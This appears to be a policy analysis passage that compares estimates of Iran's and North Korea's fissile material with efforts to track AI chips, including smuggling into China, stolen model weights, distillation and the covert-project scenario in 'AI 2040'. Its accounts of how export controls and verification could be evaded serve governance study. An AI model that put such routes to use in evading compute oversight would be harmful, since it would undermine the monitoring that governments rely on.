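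Satellites supplied a little information. In February 2026 the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that satellite images showed the agency "regular vehicular activity" at the entrance. The vehicles could have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or reinforcing the tunnels. As solid UF6, the entire stock of 60 percent uranium would fill only about 130 liters, less than a bathtub. Iran has to divide it among many small cylinders to prevent a chain reaction, but a few ordinary trucks could still carry it.

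Satellite images are better for following construction. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* (2021) describes how Stanford University analysts used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images of Natanz. They dated the start of work on a new underground hall to between 30 August and 14 September 2020 and saw nine times as many vehicles over the next three months. When traffic fell in the spring, they inferred that the excavation was largely complete and that fitting out the hall would take another 18 to 24 months. They couldn't tell from the images what Iran would install inside.

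On 28 February 2026, the day after the IAEA's report on the Isfahan tunnels, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear sites. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the 60 percent uranium was still at Isfahan. In October he said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Satellites can support this kind of statement about large, known sites, but they can't rule out a cafeteria-sized plant somewhere else.

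The plant that Iran declared in June 2025 shows that a declaration tells inspectors little if they cannot visit the site. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency still "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, but nobody has confirmed this. By November 2026, inspectors could enter only Bushehr and had lost track of about 8,600 kg of low-enriched uranium.

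Because of these gaps, the IAEA can no longer conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. On 18 November, Grossi said the agency could not say where the uranium was or what had happened to it, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026). The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, which suggests that it has not learned everything it wants to know from its own sensors either.

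Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war has ended permanently and its other conditions are met. It also suspects that inspections would help its enemies assess how well their weapons worked. This concern has some basis, since a record of what survived in a tunnel would also show how effective the bombs were.

If inspectors do return, they can weigh the surviving cylinders, measure the uranium's enrichment and compare the total with their last one. The two totals may not match even if Iran has hidden nothing, because some of the uranium may lie under rubble or have leaked from broken cylinders. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of the 60 percent uranium. If just 10 percent of the stock were missing from their count, the inspectors could not rule out that Iran had kept enough for a bomb.

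## Estimating fissile material stockpiles at Yongbyon

Inspectors weighed Iran's uranium until June 2025, so later estimates start from a measurement. No outsider has measured North Korea's enriched uranium, and the country expelled the last IAEA inspectors in 2009. Analysts estimate its stockpiles from what they can see of the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang, and a few other sites. They can estimate plutonium fairly well, but the top of a single published range for uranium can be more than five times the bottom.

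### Plutonium from a reactor's heat

Most of North Korea's plutonium comes from a small reactor that started up in 1986. Analysts call it the 5-megawatt reactor after its electrical output, but it can produce 20 to 25 megawatts of heat. It runs on natural uranium and uses graphite to slow the neutrons. A megawatt-day of heat requires the fission of about one gram of uranium, and in a reactor of this type every ten fissions leave enough spare neutrons to make eight or nine atoms of plutonium. This refines the rough figure of one gram per megawatt-day:

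plutonium in grams = 0.9 × heat output in megawatts × days of operation

At a rate of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the reactor makes 5.4 kg when it runs at 20 megawatts for 300 days, which is about two-thirds of a significant quantity. This rate applies only to lightly used fuel.

| Average heat output | 200 days | 250 days | 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW | 2.7 kg | 3.4 kg | 4.1 kg |
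| 20 MW | 3.6 kg | 4.5 kg | 5.4 kg |
| 25 MW | 4.5 kg | 5.6 kg | 6.8 kg |

38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) gives a maximum of 6 kg a year, which would take 333 days of operation at 20 megawatts or 267 days at 25.

Satellite images are good for tracking how many days a reactor runs. Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site*, describe an image from 5 December 2025 that shows the reactor discharging hot water and steam rising from the turbine building. They also tracked a newer light-water reactor next to it, which can produce 100 megawatts of heat. Its outflow was last visible on 8 August, reappeared on 13 November, stopped again, and was steady from 24 November. The IAEA had separately concluded that this reactor shut down in early August.

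Power is much harder to measure. Cooling water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius has to flow at about half a cubic meter a second to carry away 20 megawatts. Analysts can estimate the water's temperature from thermal satellite images but not its flow rate, so they have to assume a power level.

This assumption can change the answer greatly. The small reactor showed signs of operating from July 2021 until August 2024, when it apparently stopped for refueling. If it had run at 20 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would have produced about 16 kg of plutonium in those three years. North Korea began reprocessing fuel from the reactor in January 2025, and Burkhard and Bridges consider 4 to 6 kg a reasonable estimate of the plutonium it separated, given the reactor's age. If North Korea reprocessed the whole load, their estimate implies that the reactor averaged only 4 to 6 megawatts over the three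 years, including the time it was shut down.

Analysts also need to know when North Korea reprocessed the fuel, since only separated plutonium can go into a bomb. A coal-fired boiler house supplies steam to the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, so smoke from its stack may mean that a reprocessing campaign has begun. Deliveries of chemicals are another sign. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) inferred from thermal images that North Korea ran at least two unreported campaigns between September 2016 and June 2017, but could not determine how much plutonium they produced. Krypton-85 would be more specific evidence of reprocessing, but it would not give a better measure of the amount.

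The light-water reactor could eventually matter more than the small reactor. Burkhard and Bridges estimate that it could produce up to about 20 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. They don't know whether North Korea has the equipment to reprocess the light-water reactor's fuel, which differs chemically from the small reactor's.

### The declaration of 1992

In its first declaration of nuclear material to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) rounds this to 100 grams, far too little for a bomb. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and took wipe samples from surfaces inside the plant.

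Laboratories could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, and it then starts to build up again. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is

t = ln(1 + R) / λ

where λ is the decay constant, here 0.0485 per year. By mid-1992, R would have been about 0.10 in plutonium separated in 1990. It would have been about 0.16 in plutonium from 1989 and 0.05 in plutonium from 1991. If North Korea's account was true, every sample should have given the same age. Instead, the IAEA found plutonium from at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

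A second ratio contradicted the declaration. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains relative to plutonium-239. Plutonium extracted from the fuel should have the same ratio as the traces left in the waste. The plutonium that North Korea had handed over did not match the waste, so there had to be other plutonium that the inspectors hadn't seen.

The samples proved the declaration false but couldn't show how much plutonium was missing, because a speck of dust has the same isotope ratios whether it came from 10 grams of plutonium or 10 kilograms. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs, because it had shut down the reactor in 1989 for long enough to replace much of its fuel. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, which might have helped determine the amount, but North Korea refused.

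The fuel still in the reactor offered another way to check. Inspectors could determine each rod's burnup, the heat it had produced per ton of uranium, from its fission products. Rods that had been there since 1986 would have a higher burnup than replacements put in after 1989. The inspectors wanted to set aside about 300 of the 8,000 rods, chosen by position. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor without allowing this and mixed up the rods, which destroyed most of the evidence. The fuel also contained plutonium. *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure* puts the usual burnup of this reactor's fuel at 600 to 700 megawatt-days per ton, at which a full load of 50 tons would contain roughly 30 kg of plutonium.

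### The hall that satellites missed

For years North Korea denied that it was enriching uranium. On 12 November 2010 it showed an enrichment plant to three visitors from Stanford University, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, recalls expecting a few small groups of centrifuges and seeing more than a thousand, in rows below the observation windows. His hosts said that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, and that it was making low-enriched fuel for the light-water reactor.

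Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a fuel rod factory. North Korea had since gutted it and installed the centrifuges without foreign analysts noticing, although it stood in one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. Hecker could not confirm that the plant was running. He worried most that a second plant of equal or greater size existed somewhere else.

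An outsider can estimate a plant's output of highly enriched uranium as follows:

HEU per year = centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge × share of the year they run / SWU per kg of HEU

If 2,000 centrifuges run all year at 4 SWU each, and each kilogram of highly enriched uranium takes 200 SWU, the plant could make 40 kg a year. This matches Hecker's figure for the plant if North Korea reconfigured it to make bomb material. Analysts cannot read any of these numbers off a satellite image.

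Analysts usually estimate the number of centrifuges from the floor area. In *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, Lewis and Lair (2025) calculate that the main hall at one older plant has about 0.7 square meters of floor per centrifuge, while the second hall at Yongbyon has 0.5. An analyst who applied the older plant's spacing to the second hall would miss more than a quarter of its centrifuges.

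The capacity of each centrifuge depends on its design. North Korea's machines look like the Pakistani P-2, and most analysts assume each produces about 4 SWU a year. Heinonen (2020) notes that weaker materials would reduce output. North Korea claims to have better models, but according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities*, analysts can't verify this quantitatively from photographs of the halls.

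Analysts are unsure how long the centrifuges have run because centrifuges give off so little heat. They used to count the cooling units outside the Yongbyon plant, which went from three to six when North Korea doubled the floor space in 2013. But North Korea removed one in 2020 and the other five in 2021, and Burkhard and Bridges still don't know how it has kept the halls at a constant temperature since then. If an AI data center's cooling units were removed, that would be a strong sign that it had shut down.

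Even an enrichment plant that runs all year may be making reactor fuel. By Hecker's figures, the 2010 plant would need about two years to make one load of fuel for the light-water reactor, and could instead make 80 kg of highly enriched uranium in that time. The Institute for Science and International Security (2012) still put the lower bound of its estimate of North Korea's weapon-grade uranium at zero.

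### Kangson and the new building

In 2018, researchers at the Middlebury Institute publicly identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. Some specialists thought the building was more likely a workshop for centrifuge parts. In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges. Lewis and Lair match the hall in the photographs to Kangson. They estimate that the plant's main hall holds 3,936 centrifuges in 24 cascades, the linked groups through which the uranium gas passes, and can make 73 kg of highly enriched uranium a year.

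Analysts then recognized another plant partly by its resemblance to Kangson. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, North Korea started a new building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024 and had largely finished the outside by early June 2025. Burkhard and Bridges measured it at 117 by 45 meters, compared with 115 by 48 for the main building at Kangson. By November 2025, it had six cooling units, a security wall and what looked like a power supply.

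While the building was under construction, Lewis and Lair estimated from its floor area that it could hold 24 to 32 cascades and make 73 to 98 kg a year. Kim visited the finished plant on 3 June 2026, and state media again published photographs. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the IAEA matched the photographs to the building and saw cascades on two floors, with room for up to 28.

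Estimates of how much the plant can produce still differ, despite the photographs. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites one expert who counts about 4,600 centrifuges in the 28 cascades. VERTIC, a London nonprofit that specializes in verification, counts about 9,184, also in 28 cascades, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. The first count is about 164 machines per cascade, as in the older halls, and the second is 328, twice as many. Lewis and Lair's method gives 85 kg a year for 28 cascades of the smaller size, while VERTIC estimates 160 kg.

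The estimates from VERTIC and from Lewis and Lair are much closer for the older halls. Subtracting VERTIC's figure for the new plant from its national total of 375 kg a year leaves 215 kg, close to Lewis and Lair's 232 kg. This agreement only modestly supports either figure, because both rely on the same photographs and similar assumptions about the centrifuges. In April 2026, Grossi said the increase was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

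### How much North Korea may have

The table compares recent estimates. The first row comes from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, and its figures appear in SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, makes its own estimate of warheads. VERTIC's figures come from its *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*. The minister's figures come from AFP's *North Korea could have up to 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium* (2025), and Grossi's come from Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*.

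| Who estimates | As of | Plutonium | HEU | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel, in SIPRI | Start of 2025 | About 40 kg | 330–1,860 kg | – |
| South Korea's unification minister | September 2025 | – | Up to 2,000 kg | – |
| VERTIC | End of 2025 | – | Up to 1,800–2,600 kg | – |
| SIPRI | January 2026 | – | – | About 60 assembled, material for at least 90 |
| Grossi, IAEA | April 2026 | – | – | "a few dozen" |

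The minister attributed his figure to intelligence agencies, but officials reportedly said later that it came from civilian experts, so it may not be independent of the other figures.

The panel's plutonium estimate is fairly well grounded. North Korea reportedly declared 37 kg in 2008, within the range of 24 to 42 kg that Hecker gave two years later. The panel accounts for the fuel that North Korea unloaded in 2009, 2016 and 2018, and subtracts the plutonium used in its six nuclear tests. Even a large error in this estimate would change the total by only a few bombs.

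The uranium estimates differ mainly because analysts make different assumptions about how many halls North Korea has and how long each has been running. Lewis and Lair say Kangson was completed in 2003. At 73 kg a year, its main hall could have made about 1,500 kg from 2004 through 2024, which is roughly the gap between the panel's low and high estimates. If the hall stood empty or made centrifuge parts for the first ten years, the figure drops to about 800 kg. The panel names only Yongbyon in its table of enrichment plants, at 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, but notes that North Korea probably has at least one other. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites VERTIC's later estimate for the whole country, 90,900 SWU a year.

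VERTIC's own estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. It had calculated that North Korea could have made between 280 and 2,100 kg by the end of 2023. Two more years at about 215 kg a year would raise the bottom of that range to about 710 kg, but VERTIC's new range starts at 1,800 kg. Most of that increase came from revising its estimate of earlier production. The photographs showed more tightly packed centrifuges than VERTIC had assumed, and VERTIC dropped many of the scenarios it had considered possible. However, North Korea chose what to photograph, and it benefits if its enemies believe it has a large arsenal.

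The number of warheads a stockpile could supply depends on how much material each one is assumed to need. A significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium weighs about 28 kg. If each uranium bomb needs that much and each plutonium bomb needs 8 kg of plutonium, the stockpile estimated by the panel would be enough for 17 to 72 bombs. SIPRI's figure from a year later is at least 90, which requires a uranium stockpile near or above the top of the panel's range, less material per bomb, or both. SIPRI also thinks that North Korea has not turned all its material into warheads.

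Every estimate could be too low if there are enrichment halls nobody has found or measured, just as an estimate of a country's AI chips could miss an undeclared stock. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists Kusong, northwest of Pyongyang, as a third suspected enrichment site, and South Korea's minister said there were four. Grossi reported on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had begun another extension of the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October. He did not say how many centrifuges the extension could hold.

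## Why AI chips are a weaker chokepoint than fissile material

Analysts can turn an estimate of North Korea's uranium into a rough number of bombs because nobody can build a bomb without fissile material. MIRI's proposal to track AI chips from the factory onward assumes a similar link between chips and advanced AI. Both approaches treat the input as a chokepoint, meaning that every project needs it and few suppliers can provide it, so monitoring or withholding it constrains all of them.

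Fissile material works as a chokepoint for six separate reasons:

1. Every nuclear weapon needs it.
2. It is hard to make, and an enrichment or reprocessing plant takes years to build.
3. It has few other uses. A country can run ordinary power reactors without highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.
4. Each bomb needs a roughly fixed amount. A skilled designer might manage with half or a third of a significant quantity, but physics sets a floor.
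5. It carries physical marks. The isotopes in a speck of dust can show how far somebody enriched uranium.
6. Nobody can copy a finished bomb. A state that steals one has one.

Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. For example, Kemp argues that nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges. AI chips are at least as hard to make as enriched uranium, but they are a much weaker chokepoint on most of the other points.

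### Hard to make, for now

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for chips as a chokepoint and has an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium. AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone who has data or an algorithm can share it freely. The paper gives four reasons why compute is easier to control. Large projects need thousands of chips and a lot of power, which makes them detectable. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to hand them over. Computing capacity is easy to measure. A few companies dominate the supply chain.

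Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.

Chips are arguably a tighter chokepoint than enriched uranium in one respect, which is how hard they are to produce. Pakistan and North Korea built enrichment plants although neither is rich, while China, with the world's second-largest economy, has not matched TSMC. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which wants tighter American controls, reports that China still cannot make frontier AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants. Similarly, *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, quotes the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying that money is not the problem and that "bans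 on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the whole comparison. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. It argues that AI has no such input, because the dominance of a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, and export controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes. On this view, controls can delay competitors but cannot permanently deny them the technology.

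The claim that AI has no input of this kind is too strong. Since 2022 the United States has required a license to export the fastest chips and has by default refused licenses for China, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). DeepSeek's complaint suggests that the refusals hurt. AI Frontiers also overstates how geographically concentrated the raw materials for nuclear weapons are. Many countries have uranium ore, and the hard part is enriching it.

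CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* makes a stronger argument about time. It warns Western governments not to be surprised when China catches up, because Chinese authorities will keep supporting high-tech industries even if the wider economy is weak. But the American lead in enrichment was temporary too. By late 1951, six years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb containing uranium-235. Fissile material remained worth monitoring because it could still be traced, a bomb still required a fixed amount of it, and most industries still had little use for it.

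AI chips are useful to almost every industry. C4ADS notes that China wants them for commercial, medical and other civilian work, as well as for its armed forces and for surveillance of minorities and dissidents. Withholding them therefore does much more economic damage than withholding highly enriched uranium. Because the chips are so widely used, there is also a large legitimate stock that a government could draw on for a secret project. A country with a million AI chips in ordinary use could get 30,000 by diverting only 3 percent.

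### An amount that keeps shrinking

Thirty thousand chips is about what a training run of 10²⁶ operations requires. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report runs above that size. The calculation is as follows:

1. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40 percent of the peak, or 4.0 × 10¹⁴.
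2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so one chip does about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in that time.
3. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3.4 × 10²¹ gives about 29,000 chips.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed, could halve this number.

The 29,000 chips would be 0.13 percent of the global stock at the end of 2025, which was about 22 million H100e. That total follows from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts 660,000 H100e at roughly 3 percent of the stock. If the stock has doubled since then, the share is now about 0.07 percent. At the same 40 percent efficiency, Colossus 2 could finish the run in two days and Huawei's campus at Horinger in about five weeks.

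Better algorithms further reduce the number of chips needed. The table shows results for the threefold yearly fall in computing needs that MIRI's report cites, and for a sixfold fall, to test how much the result depends on the rate. The 100 days, the H100 and the stock of 22 million stay fixed.

| Years later | Chips at 3-fold a year | Share of stock | Chips at 6-fold a year | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
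| 0 | 29,000 | 0.13% | 29,000 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 9,700 | 0.04% | 4,900 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 3,200 | 0.015% | 810 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 1,100 | 0.005% | 140 | 0.0006% |

After two years at the slower rate, the run would need about 4 megawatts. At the faster rate, it would need about 100 eight-chip servers, which many universities could house. Small projects may gain less, because some improvements help only at large scale. Still, the significant quantity has not fallen in any comparable way. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen at the slower rate, a state could now make one from a few hundred grams after three years of design work.

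However, frontier training runs are growing quickly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that the computing used for one has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate, 4.1-fold, for the most notable models since 2010. If a frontier run takes 10²⁶ operations today, at that rate one would take about 18 times as many in two years. A project that still had 29,000 chips could then easily reproduce today's best model, but it would be far behind the leaders.

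A rival's share of the world's chips is a good guide to whether it will pull ahead of everyone else, as long as the leaders need huge numbers of them. Tracking chips is less useful for detecting a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, because the number of chips needed for it soon becomes too small to track. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that some specialized models may be dangerous even though they never needed much compute.

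According to AI Frontiers, even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article gives this difference as a reason to abandon the nuclear comparison, but the difference also partly supports chip controls. If value rises gradually, a rival with one-eighteenth of the compute gets much less out of its AI, so chip controls can be worthwhile even if some chips get through. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might be an exception, because whoever built it first could gain a lasting advantage.

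### Stolen weights and borrowed answers

A state that cannot train a model might steal one. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s, which fit in a couple of servers, have enough memory to hold the weights, so the thief can try the model out without a training run.

Stolen model weights are the finished product, whereas Soviet spies stole American knowledge of how to build a bomb, and Soviet reactors still had to make the plutonium for each one.

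Lohn (2026) argued in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China had little reason to steal AI until recently, but that this is changing because the best models now give an advantage in hacking. Outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which makes them even more attractive targets. By this argument, withholding a dangerous model gives a rival a stronger reason to steal it.

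A state that steals a model still needs chips. Running thousands of copies takes thousands of chips, and so do the experiments needed to improve on the model. A state with very little hardware could use the model for some tasks but would struggle to gain a lead with it.

A developer can also imitate a model without stealing it. In a method called distillation, it collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. DeepSeek published an example with its R1 model, using about 800,000 examples to improve smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. A common rule of thumb shows how little computing this takes:

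training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 32 billion parameters on two passes through the examples, at an assumed 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per example, takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. That is about 1/65,000 of 10²⁶, and a single server with eight H100s could do it in less than a week.

The small total leaves out the training of the two models involved, the one that gives the answers and the one that learns from them. The developer can skip that training only if others have published the weights or sell access. The imitation also tends to remain weaker than the original. Still, distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from a rival's chips, and no comparable shortcut exists for enriched uranium.

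### Keeping count of China's chips

Air and dust samples from around a building can't show that it contains AI chips. Chips have serial numbers, but somebody has to get close enough to read them. Outsiders therefore depend on sales records, which people who want to evade export controls have good reason to falsify.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It drew on indictments and press investigations that describe chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, and on interviews by reporters in China with the dealers who resell them.

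The allegations add up to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100 chips, and two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. The prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, although other passages in the indictment suggest that most of the hardware went there. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors could have been diverted or miscounted, as could uranium missing from a plant's inventory.

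Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light to estimate the total from the allegations. If all the allegations are true and represent 80 percent of the trade, the total is 375,000 H100e. If they represent 10 percent, it is 3 million. Epoch's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. With the weaker allegations discounted, its median estimate was 530,000.

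Epoch also made an estimate from the sellers' side, multiplying the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. In 2024 there were probably between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e through 2025. The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that the agreement only mildly supports either. An earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, was 452,000. Epoch's is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were new and fast.

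Epoch describes the 300,000 H100e of alleged smuggling as a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million H100e, and all the AI compute inside China at roughly 1.5 million if the alleged smuggling is included.

| AI compute in China at the end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | About 1.2 million |
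| Smuggled chips, Epoch's median | 660,000 |
| Total | About 1.9 million |
| Total if smuggling was at the ends of Epoch's range | 1.5 to 2.8 million |

China therefore had between 8 and 9 percent of the world's stock by the median estimate. That range is much narrower than the fivefold range for North Korea's uranium, though errors in the other figures would widen it. Chips are easier to count than centrifuges inside a closed country, partly because so many pass through American companies first, but a chip count is a weaker guide to what the owner can do.

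The table omits some ways around the controls. Chinese companies can rent chips in data centers abroad, which American rules generally permit if the customer is not on a sanctions list and the use is not restricted. Epoch's estimate excludes rented chips. A count of the chips in China would miss a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia, although the owner of the data center would know who the customer was.

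Manufacturers can also lose track of parts before anyone assembles them. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, made by TSMC. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the die for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC knew exactly how many dies it had made, but not who would end up with them. Some estimates put the number that reached Huawei this way at more than 2 million. Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so 2 million could make a million chips, or about 760,000 H100e, if none were spoiled in assembly. That exceeds Epoch's median estimate for all the smuggled chips.

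Governments also loosen the controls on purpose. In January 2026 the United States adopted a rule that allows sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The rule caps shipments at half the number already sold for use in the United States. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) estimates that Americans had bought about 85 percent of 2 million H200s, so China could buy up to 850,000. Epoch considers the effect on actual shipments uncertain, and China has itself restricted imports of some American chips.

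Even an accurate count of chips has to be adjusted for the type of chip and its intended use, whereas a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium needs no such adjustment for who made it or how they plan to use it. IFP warned of Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls, and compared this with six Colossus data centers, which is correct by number of chips. But an H20 does only about 15 percent as many operations per second as an H100, so the order amounted to some 200,000 H100e, or about one Colossus. The H20 also has fast memory, which makes it better at running finished models than this figure suggests.

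CNAS (2025) suggests that the United States require owners abroad, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically that the chips are not in China, in a way outsiders could check remotely. This could work for new Nvidia chips, but not for Nvidia chips already smuggled or for Huawei's chips.

### The covert project in AI 2040

If governments agreed to find all the chips, a state might still manage to hide some. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, contains the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much a state could do with hidden chips. Written by a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A, under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

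In the scenario, inspectors at the chip factories ensure that new chips go only to approved buyers. Both governments then locate the existing chips and move them to data centers that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most chips are in giant data centers that would be hard to hide. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent.

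Rodriguez and Cox similarly write in a podcast summary that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare. Their summary describes the same plan, so it is probably not independent support.

Alexander reports that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A member of the team, replying to a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, wrote that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal, and would have trouble using the best legal models for its research because both governments would be monitoring them. He gives the project around a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50 percent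 chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then.

The 98.5 percent figure looks optimistic given the record so far. Epoch's median estimate is that 3 percent of the world's stock has been smuggled into China, twice the share that the scenario assumes could stay hidden. Many of those chips have false customer records. But investigators in the scenario have powers they lack today, including inspectors in both countries, and people who uncover a smuggling scheme often learn about its earlier shipments.

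Missing 1.5 percent also means something different for chips than for uranium. If inspectors had lost 1.5 percent of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium, the missing 6.6 kg would have been about a sixth of a bomb's worth. For AI chips, 1.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 is 330,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations every nine days. The paper's case for accepting such a large remainder depends on the view that the project's share of the world's compute matters more than its absolute size.

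That argument holds only if nobody finds a way to build dangerous AI with much less hardware. The team therefore wants most progress in the monitored data centers to come from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a secret project can copy a published method but not a chip. Alexander concedes that the approach has a time limit, because a few scattered machines could defeat any such agreement once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model.

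Critics think this could happen much sooner. In the online discussion of AI 2040, one commenter expects researchers to discover a fundamentally more efficient way of learning that would run on modest hardware, and faults the plan for letting them publish it. Another replies that roughly 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would make such a discovery unlikely in a small laboratory. The team adds that people have long tried to design brain-like AI without success. A breakthrough remains possible, and the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

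Tom Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, worries about the chips that inspectors already know about. Under Plan A, both countries keep building data centers but agree to limits on their use. A government that broke the deal could immediately turn a huge stock of chips to forbidden research, much as Iran could have switched a known enrichment plant to making bomb material within days. The plan would put each side's data centers where the other can shut them down or destroy them, but Davidson objects that this may fail if detecting a violation takes several days.

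*What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan unusually rigorous about what inspectors can count, but points out that someone still has to decide whether a gap in the figures is an accounting error or a covert project. Megaspeed's missing processors already raise this question.

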